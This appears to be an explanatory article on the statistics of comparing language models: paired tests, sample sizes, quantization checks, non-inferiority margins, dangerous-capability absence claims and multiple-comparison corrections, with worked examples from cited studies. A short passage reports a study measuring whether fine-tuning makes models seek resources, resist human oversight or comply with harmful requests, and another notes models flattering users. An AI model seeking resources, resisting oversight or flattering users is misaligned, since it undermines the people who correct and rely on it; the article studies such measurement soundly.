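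The evaluator declares a difference when the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The measured gap varies around *d*, so to pass that threshold 80% of the time, *d* must lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The true gap therefore has to be 2.80 standard errors, and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 7.85 × (*s* − *d*²) / *d*².

In the example, *d* is 0.05 and *s* is 0.25, so the evaluator needs about 780 questions. Without pairing, the variance is the sum of the two models' variances, 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.40, and the evaluator needs about 1,470 questions for each model. With the example's 400 questions, the paired test has 52% power. It would have about 94% power with 1,200 questions, the number that would make weak evidence rare under Royall's rule at *k* = 8.

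When power is low, evaluators who publish only significant results also tend to exaggerate improvements. With 400 questions, a measured gap must reach about 4.9 points to be significant. If the true gap is five points, the significant measured gaps average almost seven.

Miller's formula for sample size has the same form but separates the variance between questions from the noise in the answers. The formula is correct, but his worked example contains an arithmetic error. The example assumes two models whose mean scores on each question are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5, and no noise in the answers. The variance of the difference is then 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24, which is 1/12, but the paper gives 1/9. Detecting a three-point gap should therefore take about 727 questions, not 969.

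The assumption of no answer noise matters more. Miller uses the example to suggest that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, but scoring a single answer per question as right or wrong adds a lot of noise. At the rate of disagreement in the running example, detecting a three-point gap takes about 2,200 questions.

Before the run, the evaluator has to guess how often the models will disagree. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. The variance of the difference between two models is usually close to the variance of a single model's score, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of questions that model solves. For a reference model that scores 60%, this is 0.24, close to the 0.2475 in the example, so the evaluator would plan for about 750 questions.

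When the number of questions is fixed, the same formula gives the smallest gap that the evaluation can detect with 80% power, roughly 2.80 × √(*s*/*n*). This is about seven points for the running example. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies the formula to two ways of selecting frames from long videos, tested on 200 questions. The two methods disagreed on 35 questions and split them 18–17. This does not show that they are equally good, because the smallest gap the test could reliably detect was 8.3 points. Other comparisons in the paper had discordant shares of 2.5% to 7.5%, so the same 200 questions were enough to detect gaps of about three to five points. A true gap of 70% of the detectable size is still significant about half the time.

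### What the leaderboard data show

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) measures how much pairing reduces the number of questions needed, using real results. The data are question-by-question scores from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of downloadable models. Kotawala compared every pair of five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on four tests: school science, sentence completion, ambiguous sentences and maths word problems. This gave ten pairs per test, or 40 comparisons. For each one, Kotawala calculated how many questions an evaluator would need to detect the observed gap with 80% power, with and without pairing.

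The median comparison needed 2.15 times as many questions without pairing as with it. This factor ranged from 1.33 to 5.39, and half the comparisons fell between 1.60 and 2.75. In theory the factor is 1/(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between the two models' results, and the 40 comparisons followed this closely. The running example has a correlation of 0.47 and so a factor of 1.9. The correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 that Anthropic reports for leading models correspond to factors of 1.4 to 3.3.

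Miller states that his formula assumes a paired analysis, but Kotawala describes it as unpaired and presents the 2.15 as a gain over it. The figure therefore measures the loss from ignoring the pairing, not an improvement on Miller's formula. Pairing also doesn't always change the result. Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six closely matched models in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, and five of the fifteen model pairs differed significantly whether or not the test used the pairing.

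A high correlation between two models' results can make a small gap easier to detect than a larger one. Kotawala also examined the ten highest-scoring models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions. The top two were versions of the same model. They differed by 1.2 points and disagreed on only 3% of the questions, so about 1,700 questions would have been enough to tell them apart. Two models from different developers, Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz, differed by 1.9 points but disagreed on 26% of the questions, so they would have needed about 5,800. Wang's rule of thumb would badly overestimate the number of questions needed for the first pair. An evaluator comparing a model with a lightly modified version of itself needs to estimate the disagreement from a pilot run.

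To check the formula, Kotawala chose three of the 40 comparisons, with gaps of about six to ten points, and repeatedly drew random samples of the recommended size from the real results. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples. With a fifth fewer questions the rate fell to around 70%, and with a fifth more it rose to nearly 90%.

Kotawala proposes that leaderboards publish a "resolution ratio" for each pair of models, which is the number of questions in the benchmark divided by the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. The benchmark is large enough if the ratio is at least 1. Of the 40 pairs, 11 had a ratio below 1. These included all seven pairs with gaps of two points or less and four of the ten with gaps between two and five points, but none of the 23 with larger gaps. In the most extreme case, two models split 241 discordant questions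 121–120, and detecting a gap that small would take about 2.4 million questions, compared with the benchmark's 1,267.

The ratio sets a stricter standard than significance. It equals (*z*/2.80)², so a result exactly at the 5% threshold has a ratio of 0.49. The running example's ratio is 0.51, meaning that 400 questions are about half as many as an evaluator should use to look for a five-point gap. One pair on HellaSwag, the sentence-completion test, is also close to the threshold. Gemma-7B beat Llama-3-8B by 295 discordant items to 249, a lead of 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. McNemar's statistic gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gives 0.054, so the verdict can depend on the version of the test even with 25 times as many questions as the example.

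Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair the ratio adds no information to the p-value. The ratio is also uncertain because the observed gap is. In the example, the confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.1 to 9.9 points. Detecting a gap of 9.9 points would take about 190 questions, while detecting a gap of 0.1 points would take more than a million. The calculation is more useful before the run, using the smallest gap that would change the decision instead of the observed gap.

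These models are small and long since surpassed, but pairing works similarly for some newer ones. Kotawala ran four commercially hosted models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,350 MMLU-Pro questions. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2 had a correlation of 0.48, about the same as in the example. The 1,350 questions were too few to resolve the 2.8-point gap between them.

### A shortcut that halves the sample

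Kotawala also tried five formulas and software tools for calculating sample sizes, using the running example's scores of 65% and 60% but a correlation of 0.30. The correct answer is 1,028 questions. According to the paper, a formula from Jacob Cohen's 1988 textbook on statistical power, the program G\*Power and the R package pwr all return 736. A user who knows that pairing reduces the required sample in proportion to the correlation might then multiply 736 by 0.70 and get 515, about half the correct number.

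Multiplying by 0.70 is valid, but 736 includes the noise in only one model's score, which is correct when comparing a model with a fixed, known score. The Python package statsmodels includes the noise in both scores and returns 1,471, which becomes 1,030 after multiplying by 0.70. Kotawala's package uses the variance of the paired difference directly and gives 1,028. Kotawala attributes the error to the user, not the calculators, and does not claim that anyone has made it in a published evaluation.

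In the running example, where the correlation is 0.47, the shortcut gives about 390 questions. An evaluator would conclude that 400 questions are enough for 80% power, when they give only 52%. Users can check a calculator by entering 65% and 60% with 80% power and a two-sided 5% test. If the answer is near 736, they should double it before adjusting for the correlation. Different functions in the same program may give different answers.

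### Asking the same question again

When a benchmark has a fixed number of questions, the evaluator can still follow Miller's advice to ask each question several times and use the average as the model's score on that question. For multiple-choice questions that the model answers without reasoning first, the evaluator can skip the repetition and use the probability the model assigns to the correct option.

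Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make the answers less random. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0 it always gives its likelier answer, so if it used to get a question right 60% of the time, it now always does. This removes the answer noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single answer was already 1/4 at the original temperature, so the total has not fallen. Averaging repeated answers no longer helps either, because they are all the same.

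Wang measured how much repeated answers help when comparing real models, which Miller did not do. In paired comparisons, Wang found that the noise from the answers is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. In the language-teaching evaluation described earlier, differences between tasks made up most of the variance, but that was the variance of a single model's score. Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels the difficulty that the two models share, and much of what remains is answer noise.

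On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from the answers. If the ratio were one half in the running example, answering each question five times would raise the power to detect a five-point gap from 52% to about 92%. On HumanEval, a smaller set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and repeated answers.

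With the same amount of computation, one answer to each of 2,000 questions would give more than 99% power. Repeating answers therefore makes sense mainly when the benchmark is fixed, or when writing and checking new questions costs more than running the models.

McNemar's test doesn't apply when each question's score is an average over several answers, because two models' scores on a question can then differ by a fraction of a point. The evaluator instead divides the average difference by its paired standard error. This method also works for right-or-wrong scores and gives *z* = 2.0 in the example. The evaluator must use one average difference per question, because five answers to the same question are not five independent results.

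## A compressed model against its original: noise, margins and claims of no difference

Companies often compress a model after training because a smaller model costs less to run. The usual method is quantization, which stores the model's internal numbers less precisely, for example in 4 or 8 bits each instead of 16. The compressed model runs faster, but some of its answers change. The developer hopes to find no difference between the two models. As in a safety decision, missing a real difference is therefore the more serious error, because users then get a worse model under the same name.

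### Testing for a drop

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, tests the null hypothesis that an altered model is as accurate as the original against the alternative that it is less accurate. The test statistic is the share of discordant items, those that only one of the two models answers correctly, that the altered model fails. Its null distribution comes from the binomial distribution, as in the exact version of McNemar's test.

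Suppose the 65% scorer in the running example were an original model and the 60% scorer its compressed version. The compressed version would fail 60 of the 100 discordant items. The one-sided p-value for that split is 2.8%, so this test would flag the compressed model at the 5% threshold, although the two-sided exact test would not.

The study uses six public benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. The smallest, on following instructions, has 541, and the largest, MMLU-Pro, has 12,032. Compression might do slight damage everywhere or serious damage in one place, so Kübler and colleagues run three tests. The pooled test treats all the questions as one large benchmark. The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the most significant drop. The largest of six drops has no simple null distribution, so they simulate one by tossing a fair coin for every discordant item, recording the largest standardised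 drop across the benchmarks, and repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of simulated drops at least as large as the real one. The third test uses Fisher's method to combine the six benchmarks' p-values into one. They flag a model if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 5%.

| Model and change | Change in accuracy (points) | Questions with a changed grade | Pooled p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
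| Llama 8B, same command run again | +0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B, different chips | +0.14 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit (FP8) | +0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit weights only | −0.11 | 4.5% | 0.21 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit working memory | −0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.6% | below 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit working memory | −0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 |
| Llama 70B, 4-bit weights | −39.46 | 53.1% | effectively 0 |

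The first two rows are controls in which the model did not change. Rerunning the same command at temperature 0 changed 331 grades, 328 of them on the mathematics benchmark. These changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled, so none of the tests flagged the rerun. In the last row, the model lost more than two thirds of its score. Kübler and colleagues suspect a bug in the software that served it, because the drop was much smaller when they checked the model in a different program.

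Their test does better than two rules of thumb from earlier work. One rule treated a drop of up to two points as negligible, so it would pass the 4-bit version of Llama 8B, whose loss is far too large to be due to chance. The other treated changes in 5% or more of the grades as a sign of damage, so it would flag the FP8 version, which showed no loss.

The paper's claim to detect drops as small as 0.3 points is weaker because it depends on the 70B model with 8-bit working memory, whose pooled p-value is 2.5%. Flagging a model when any of three tests has a p-value below 5% could produce a false-alarm rate of up to 15%. Keeping the overall rate at 5% would require a threshold of about 1.7% for each test, which the 2.5% result would not meet. A 0.61-point drop in another version of the same model is safer evidence, with a p-value of about 0.001%.

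Under the same rule, the version of Llama 8B with only its weights reduced to 8 bits also counts as degraded, although its overall loss is 0.11 points. The max-drop test and Fisher's method both give p-values of about 1.3%, mainly because of GPQA, a set of 1,192 graduate-level science questions. The compressed model missed 17 of these that the original answered correctly, and correctly answered 4 that the original missed. That result might matter more to a developer whose users ask about science than to one who cares only about the average.

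### Running the reference against itself

The binomial null distribution needs scores that are simply right or wrong. For other kinds of score, such as a rating out of seven or a weighted index, the evaluator can find the null distribution by experiment:

1. Run the reference model on all the test items twice, with the same settings, and subtract one total score from the other.
2. Repeat with fresh pairs of runs to collect many such differences.
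3. Sort the differences and set the threshold at their upper 95th percentile. With 99 differences, this is the fifth largest.
4. Run the new model and the reference once each, and declare a difference only if the new gap exceeds the threshold.

If the new model is the same as the reference, its gap comes from the same distribution as the other 99. It is then equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so the chance that it is among the top five is exactly 5%. To detect both drops and gains, the evaluator uses absolute differences.

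A 5% test needs at least 19 differences, with the threshold set at the largest. In practice 19 is too few, because the false-alarm rate is 5% only on average over the thresholds the evaluator might have obtained, and a particular threshold can be much too low or too high. The table shows how far the achieved false-alarm rate can be from 5%.

| Self-comparisons | Runs of the reference | Threshold | False-alarm rate in nine calibrations out of ten |
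|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 38 | largest | 0.3% to 15% |
| 99 | 198 | 5th largest | 2% to 9% |
| 999 | 1,998 | 50th largest | 4% to 6% |

Comparing every run with every other gives more differences from fewer runs, but those differences are not independent. Twenty runs make 190 pairs, and an unusually lucky run appears in 19 of them. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, uses the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of treating such pairs as independent, and warns that it can make confidence intervals more than ten times too narrow. He recommends at least 10 independent runs for ordinary averages, with 30 as a comfortable number, and substantially more for a 95th or 99th percentile. An evaluator with only 30 differences should estimate their standard deviation and set the threshold at 1.645 times that value, which assumes that the differences are normally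 distributed.

Suppose the reference model in the running example answers the 400 questions twice and 40 of its grades change. The difference in score between two runs then has a standard deviation of √40, or 6.3 questions, and its 95th percentile is about 10 questions, or 2.6 points. The new model's five-point lead is nearly twice that, yet it was only just significant by McNemar's test.

The two methods test different null hypotheses. Running the reference against itself keeps the questions fixed and measures only the noise in one model's answers, so it can show that the new model behaves differently from the reference on these 400 questions. McNemar's test also accounts for the choice of questions, so it can show that one model is better at questions of this kind. Two equally capable models from different developers will disagree on more questions than two runs of the same model. If they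 disagree on 100 questions, as in the example, a 2.6-point threshold gives a false-alarm rate of about 14%.

A threshold set by comparing the original model with itself can also fail a compressed model that is no less accurate. In the Amazon study, about 1.3% of grades changed when Llama 8B ran twice, which would put this threshold at roughly 0.12 points. The FP8 version changed 8.7% of the grades. A model that changed that many grades would show a drop of more than 0.12 points about a quarter of the time, even if its average accuracy were no lower. The threshold works for checking whether compression changed anything, but it is too strict for checking whether the model got worse.

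Sometimes it is right to test for any change at all, as when customers who reach a model over the internet cannot see whether the provider has quietly replaced it. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) test the null hypothesis that the model is unchanged. They look for prompts on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied, so that the model returns sometimes one and sometimes the other even at temperature 0. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. The method stores 50 answers to each of five such prompts and later compares them with three new answers to each.

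Even if nothing has changed, three new answers to a prompt with a two-way tie will all be the same a quarter of the time, so raising an alarm whenever a token goes missing would give a false-alarm rate of 25% per prompt. Chauvin and colleagues therefore averaged over the prompts and, in live monitoring, counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. Over 23 days they found eight changes among 53 commercial services, and one provider's public log directly confirmed one of them. The method can't show whether a replacement is better or worse.

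### Calibrating a test that should read zero

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) also compares a model with itself, but uses the result to choose the number of prompts rather than to set a threshold. The prompts ask for explanations, short programs and similar text with no answer key, so another AI model rates each response from 1 to 7. The original model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers each of 220 prompts twice. Each altered version answers each prompt once, and its score on that prompt is its rating minus the average of the original's two ratings.

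The difference between the original's two answers should average zero, however biased the judge is, because the judge cannot favour one over the other. Kaplan measured −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to +0.08. An altered version's score varied by about 0.84 points from prompt to prompt, which gives a confidence interval of ±0.11 with 220 prompts. An interval of ±0.2 would need only 70 prompts, and ±0.05 would need about 1,100. Most of this noise comes from the model's answers. Rating the same text twice moved a score by about 0.26 points, while a fresh answer from the same model moved it by 0.94, so adding prompts reduces the noise much more than improving the judge.

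A test can also show no difference because it is too insensitive to detect one. Kaplan guards against this with positive controls, which are altered versions already known to be worse. Two versions skipped almost half of the network's layers, and earlier experiments had put their losses at 0.59 and 1.05 points. Kaplan recorded these figures as predictions before the run, and the new losses were 1.07 and 1.67. The test detected the damage and ranked the two versions correctly, but both losses were well above the predictions. Kaplan attributes the gap to a higher temperature and harder problems than in the earlier experiments.

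Speculative decoding serves as a further control, which checks the software. A small model proposes tokens, and the original accepts or rejects them by a rule that, in theory, leaves the distribution of its output unchanged. Any measured loss therefore points to a fault in the program, and this control revealed two faults during development. On a second model, Llama 8B, it gave a reading of −0.14 with an interval from −0.27 to −0.01. Four readings across the two models should have been zero, and the chance that noise alone would put at least one this far off is nearly one in five. But the answers to hard problems in that test were also about a third longer than the original's, which suggests a real fault. Kaplan could not find the cause.

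Before the run, Kaplan set 0.3 points as the smallest loss that would matter. Across all prompts, the 4-bit version of Qwen scored 0.01 points above the original, and the interval around that difference was well within the 0.3-point margin. The 3-bit version of Qwen lost 0.70 points, and the 3-bit version of Llama lost 1.84.

A second study, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), applies the design to safety. It measures whether fine-tuning (further training on new data) makes a model more likely to seek resources for itself, resist human oversight or comply with harmful requests. Forty versions of two models answered every question twice. The 95% interval for the difference between the two rounds excluded zero for 2, 1 and 0 of the 40 versions on the three sets of questions. A false-alarm rate of 5% would give about 2 per set. These results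 are reassuring but imprecise, since a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 17% could plausibly produce 2 in 40.

For positive controls, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of harmful answers. Training Qwen3.5-9B entirely on harmful advice lowered its rate of acceptable answers about self-interest by 12 points, compared with training on correct advice. Kaplan also reports the smallest change the study could detect 80% of the time. On self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen with step-by-step reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Llama or for Qwen with reasoning off. On harmful requests, where there were only 35 questions, it was 11 to 23 points, so a ten-point rise in harmful compliance could easily be reported as "no change".

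The drift study reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval, so readers can apply their own margin, whereas the compression study fixed its margins before measuring. A model trained on 75% harmful advice was within 3 points of one trained on correct advice when both reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same model was 30 points worse. A finding of no difference therefore holds only for the settings the evaluator tested, and many customers turn reasoning down or off to save money.

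### Three rules for claiming no harm

A developer releasing an updated model has to show that it is no worse than the current one, or, for a dangerous ability, no more capable. A test that finds no difference cannot show this. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares three rules for the decision. Each needs a margin, the largest drop the developer will accept.

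- The point-estimate rule accepts the new model if its measured drop is within the margin.
- The no-detected-harm rule accepts it unless the data show, with 95% confidence, that the drop exceeds the margin.
- The confidence-bound rule accepts it only if the data show, with 95% confidence, that the drop is within the margin. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

The last two rules sound alike but put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose true score is 0.20 below the old model's, using a margin of 0.05 and a measurement with a standard error of 0.10. The no-detected-harm rule accepts this model with probability 0.558, and the confidence-bound rule accepts it with probability 0.00083.

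| Standard error | Point-estimate rule accepts | No-detected-harm rule accepts | Confidence-bound rule accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 9% | 0.0002% |
| 0.10 | 7% | 56% | 0.08% |
| 0.20 | 23% | 81% | 0.8% |

Under the no-detected-harm rule, a developer can make approval more likely by running a smaller, noisier evaluation. Under the confidence-bound rule, a model worse than the margin allows has at most a 5% chance of passing, and a noisy evaluation hurts the developer because it makes good models more likely to fail. The point-estimate rule reliably rejects models whose true drop is several standard errors beyond the margin, but accepts nearly half of those whose drop is just past it.

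The gap widens when the developer checks several languages or subjects separately. Zhang and colleagues simulated 32 such groups, and in one of them the new model was slightly worse than the margin allowed. The no-detected-harm rule accepted the model in 99.7% of trials, up from 92.7% with a single group, because testing more groups means making each test stricter to avoid false alarms, and stricter tests detect less harm. The confidence-bound rule accepted it in 2.6% of trials. That rule needs no such correction because the model has to pass in every group, including the one where it does harm, and its chance of passing there is at most 5%.

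Zhang and colleagues also tried the confidence-bound rule on small models that recognise handwritten digits. It rejected every update, including one that improved average accuracy, because the test sets were too small to show that no group did worse.

### Applying the rules

The same is true of a claim about capability in the running example. Suppose the developer says that the new model leads the reference by no more than five points, and the measured lead is exactly five. The claim barely meets the point-estimate rule. It easily meets the no-detected-harm rule, because the lead could plausibly be as small as 0.9 points. But it fails the confidence-bound rule, because the one-sided 95% upper bound on the lead is 5 + 1.645 × 2.5, or about 9 points.

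To pass with 100 discordant items, the new model could win at most 51 of them. Equally capable models would meet that limit only 62% of the time, so 400 questions are too few for a five-point margin. For an 80% chance of passing, the evaluator needs about 620 questions if the models are equal and about 1,700 if the new model is really two points better. With a two-point margin, equal models need about 3,900 questions. The required number is proportional to the inverse square of the distance between the true gap and the margin.

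An evaluator can find a statistically significant difference and still show that it is too small to matter. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether models behave less safely inside scaffolds, programs that wrap a model and manage its work. He registered a margin of two percentage points in advance and scored 60,112 responses from six models. Two scaffolds each lowered the safety score by 0.8 points. With so many responses, both drops were significant, but their confidence intervals were within the margin, so he counted both scaffolds as equivalent to direct use of the model. A third scaffold, which splits a question into pieces, lowered the score by 7.3 points and failed the equivalence test.

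Those figures are averages over six models and four benchmarks. On one benchmark, which measures whether models flatter users by agreeing with them, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer who deploys only one of the models therefore can't rely on a margin that holds on average.

The same is true in the Amazon study. Kübler and colleagues write that the FP8 version of Llama 8B raises no accuracy concerns. Over all 25,282 questions, the upper bound on its loss is about 0.3 points, so the claim passes the confidence-bound rule for any larger margin. On the 541 instruction-following questions alone, the measured loss is 0.9 points and the upper bound is 3.3. The version with 8-bit working memory is certainly worse than the original, but its loss is at most about 1.1 points, so a developer with a two-point margin could accept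 it.

In his compression study, Kaplan concludes that the 4-bit version of Qwen is indistinguishable from the original to within 0.3 points in every subject area, but the results do not meet the same rule in every area. For English prose, arithmetic and short programs, the confidence interval is within the margin. For Chinese, the measured loss is 0.16 points, but the 90% interval extends to a loss of about 0.38. The Chinese result meets the point-estimate and no-detected-harm rules but not the confidence-bound rule. Kaplan's own table of results lists it as undetermined, and forty prompts were too few to settle the question.

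Statements that a new model shows "no significant increase" in a dangerous ability need the same check. Without a stated margin and an upper bound, such a statement meets only the no-detected-harm rule, with a margin of zero. To make it meet the confidence-bound rule, the developer can publish the largest increase consistent with the data.

### Calling a capability absent

Sometimes a developer compares the new model with a fixed limit instead of a reference model to claim that it cannot do something dangerous. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat this as a one-sided test. The null hypothesis is that the model's success rate is at or above a threshold the evaluator sets, such as 1% of attempts. The evaluator can call the capability absent only if the model succeeds too rarely to fit that hypothesis. This is the confidence-bound rule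 with the threshold rate in place of the margin.

If a model's true success rate is 1%, the probability that it never succeeds in *n* independent attempts is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 attempts. For a success rate of 0.1%, this takes about 3,000 attempts. At the same 5% level, the 520 clean prompts in Kaur's example rule out failure rates above about 0.6%, but not the rate of one in 1,000 that she considered.

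A model that succeeds in 0.2% of attempts is at one fifth of a 1% threshold, yet it has only a 55% chance of recording no successes in 299 attempts. With about 630 attempts, the evaluator can allow up to two successes and still reject the 1% rate, and the same model passes about 87% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a version of the test that checks results as they come in, which needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent.

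They applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of an absent capability had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. For example, an evaluation with no successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a success rate of almost 6%.

Small evaluations are a particular problem when both models score zero. Suppose the new model and its predecessor both fail all 50 tasks in a test of cyberattack skills. With no discordant items, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an upper bound of zero on the new model's lead, which wrongly implies that the two are exactly equal. The correct bound comes from the same calculation as for a single model. If the new model could solve 6% of such tasks and its predecessor none, the new model would still fail all 50 about one time in 22. The evaluator can therefore claim only that the new model's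 lead is less than about six points.

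## Six models on 1,497 questions: many comparisons and early stopping

The tests so far are for comparing one pair of models and checking the results once. But a leaderboard ranks many models, a developer often tries many versions of a model before releasing one, and a team that pays for every answer may check the results as they arrive. Each extra comparison or check is another chance to be misled, so a 5% threshold for each one no longer keeps the overall risk at 5%.

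### Every pair at once

Four models make six pairs. If an evaluator tests each pair at 5% and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among equally capable models (the family-wise error rate) is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Mandujano Reyes simulated 2,000 evaluations of four equal models on 400 shared questions and found a rate of 19%. The simulated rate is lower because the pairs share models. A model that happens to score badly loses to several others at once, so the false alarms are concentrated in fewer evaluations. Six equal models make 15 pairs, and the rate rises to about 37%.

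Mandujano Reyes proposes the following procedure:

1. Treat each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect for the model, an effect for the question and leftover noise. The question effect is the same for every model, so it absorbs the difficulty that the models share.
2. Test all the models together with a single "omnibus" test, whose null hypothesis is that they are equally capable. Its statistic, *F*, divides the variation between the models' averages by the leftover noise.
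3. If the omnibus test rejects that hypothesis, compare the pairs, with a stricter threshold that allows for the number of comparisons.
4. If the questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, add an effect for the group and keep the one for the question.

With two models, *F* is the square of the paired *z* statistic, so the procedure extends the paired test to any number of models. In the simulation, the omnibus test had a false-alarm rate of 5.2%.

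Step 3 still needs the stricter threshold. The omnibus test limits false alarms only when all the models are equal, which Hartog and Lei (2026) call weak control in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*. If one of the six models is much worse than the rest, the omnibus test will almost certainly reject, and uncorrected tests among the other five would produce false alarms at close to the usual inflated rate.

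The real data are the answers of six open models, each with 6 to 7 billion parameters, to 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions from 14 subjects. The scores ran from 23.8% to 29.1%. The omnibus test gave *F* = 4.45 and a p-value of 0.0005. A version that ignored which question each answer belonged to lost much of this evidence, giving *F* = 2.90 and a p-value of 0.013.

### Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg on one list

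Five of the 15 pairs have p-values below 0.05. The table lists the six smallest, with the thresholds that two standard corrections set.

| Rank | Better model | Worse model | Gap (points) | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral Instruct v0.1 | 5.3 | below 0.001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | Mistral Instruct v0.2 | Mistral Instruct v0.1 | 4.0 | 0.001 | 0.0036 | 0.0067 |
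| 3 | Mistral v0.1 | Yi-6B | 3.8 | 0.003 | 0.0038 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | Mistral v0.1 | Qwen1.5 Chat | 3.7 | 0.009 | 0.0042 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | Yi-6B-Chat | Mistral Instruct v0.1 | 3.3 | 0.010 | 0.0045 | 0.0167 |
| 6 | Mistral Instruct v0.2 | Yi-6B | 2.5 | 0.051 | 0.0050 | 0.0200 |

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0033 for every pair. Holm's procedure starts with the same threshold but raises it after each significant result. The evaluator sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14, and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. Here the fourth p-value, 0.009, is above 0.05/12, so the evaluator declares three differences significant and stops before testing Yi-6B-Chat's lead over Mistral Instruct v0.1.

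Holm's thresholds can relax while keeping the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. Suppose ten of the 15 null hypotheses are true. Before the procedure first rejects a true one, it can have rejected at most the five false ones, so at least ten remain and the threshold is at most 0.05/10. A false alarm therefore requires one of the ten true hypotheses to have a p-value below 0.005, which has a probability of at most ten times 0.005, or 5%. The argument works for any number of true hypotheses and any relationship between the tests.

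Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the differences the evaluator declares. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *i* with *i* × 0.05/15. The evaluator then finds the largest rank whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and declares that difference and every one with a smaller rank. The fifth p-value, 0.010, is below its threshold of 0.0167, and no later one passes, so the evaluator declares five differences, the same five as with no correction. The procedure still protects the evaluator, because if only one or two p-values had been small, the threshold for them would have been much stricter.

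The original proof of the 5% guarantee assumes that the tests are independent, and later work extended it to some kinds of positive dependence. The fifteen comparisons among six models don't clearly meet either condition. A stricter version, valid under any dependence, divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/15, about 3.3. With it, only the three differences found by Holm's method are significant.

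The choice between the two error rates depends on the consequences of a mistake. If a developer will announce that its model beats a named rival, the family-wise rate is the right one to control, because a single false alarm would lead to a false announcement. If an evaluator is screening 15 pairs to decide which deserve a larger test, the false discovery rate fits better, because missing a real difference is worse than an occasional wasted follow-up.

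Mandujano Reyes also analyzed the answers with a mixed model, which treats subjects and questions as random draws and estimates a single noise level for all pairs. The third pair's p-value became 0.0034, just above Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033, and the paper presents this as a case where the verdict depends on which of two sound procedures the evaluator uses. The conflict disappears with a better correction. The p-value is below Holm's threshold of 0.0038 for this pair, and Tukey's test, which is designed for comparing all pairs, gives an adjusted p-value of 0.040, below the 0.05 cutoff.

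The Chandrahas analysis covers nine models on MMLU, which make 36 pairs. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. Without the correction, all three would have been significant, with p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. Pairing the models' answers would probably have made some of these gaps significant even after correction, but the public scores did not allow it.

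In the running example, the 60–40 split has a p-value of 0.046. If this were one of two comparisons, Bonferroni's threshold would be 0.025 and the new model's lead would not be significant. If it were one of 15, the new model would need at least 65 wins out of 100.

### The best of 27

A developer can also overestimate a model by selecting it from many variants. Suppose it tests 27 equally capable variants and releases the one with the highest score. Each score is the same true level plus noise, so the developer has chosen the variant whose noise raised its score the most. The largest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the released variant's score will be about two standard errors too high.

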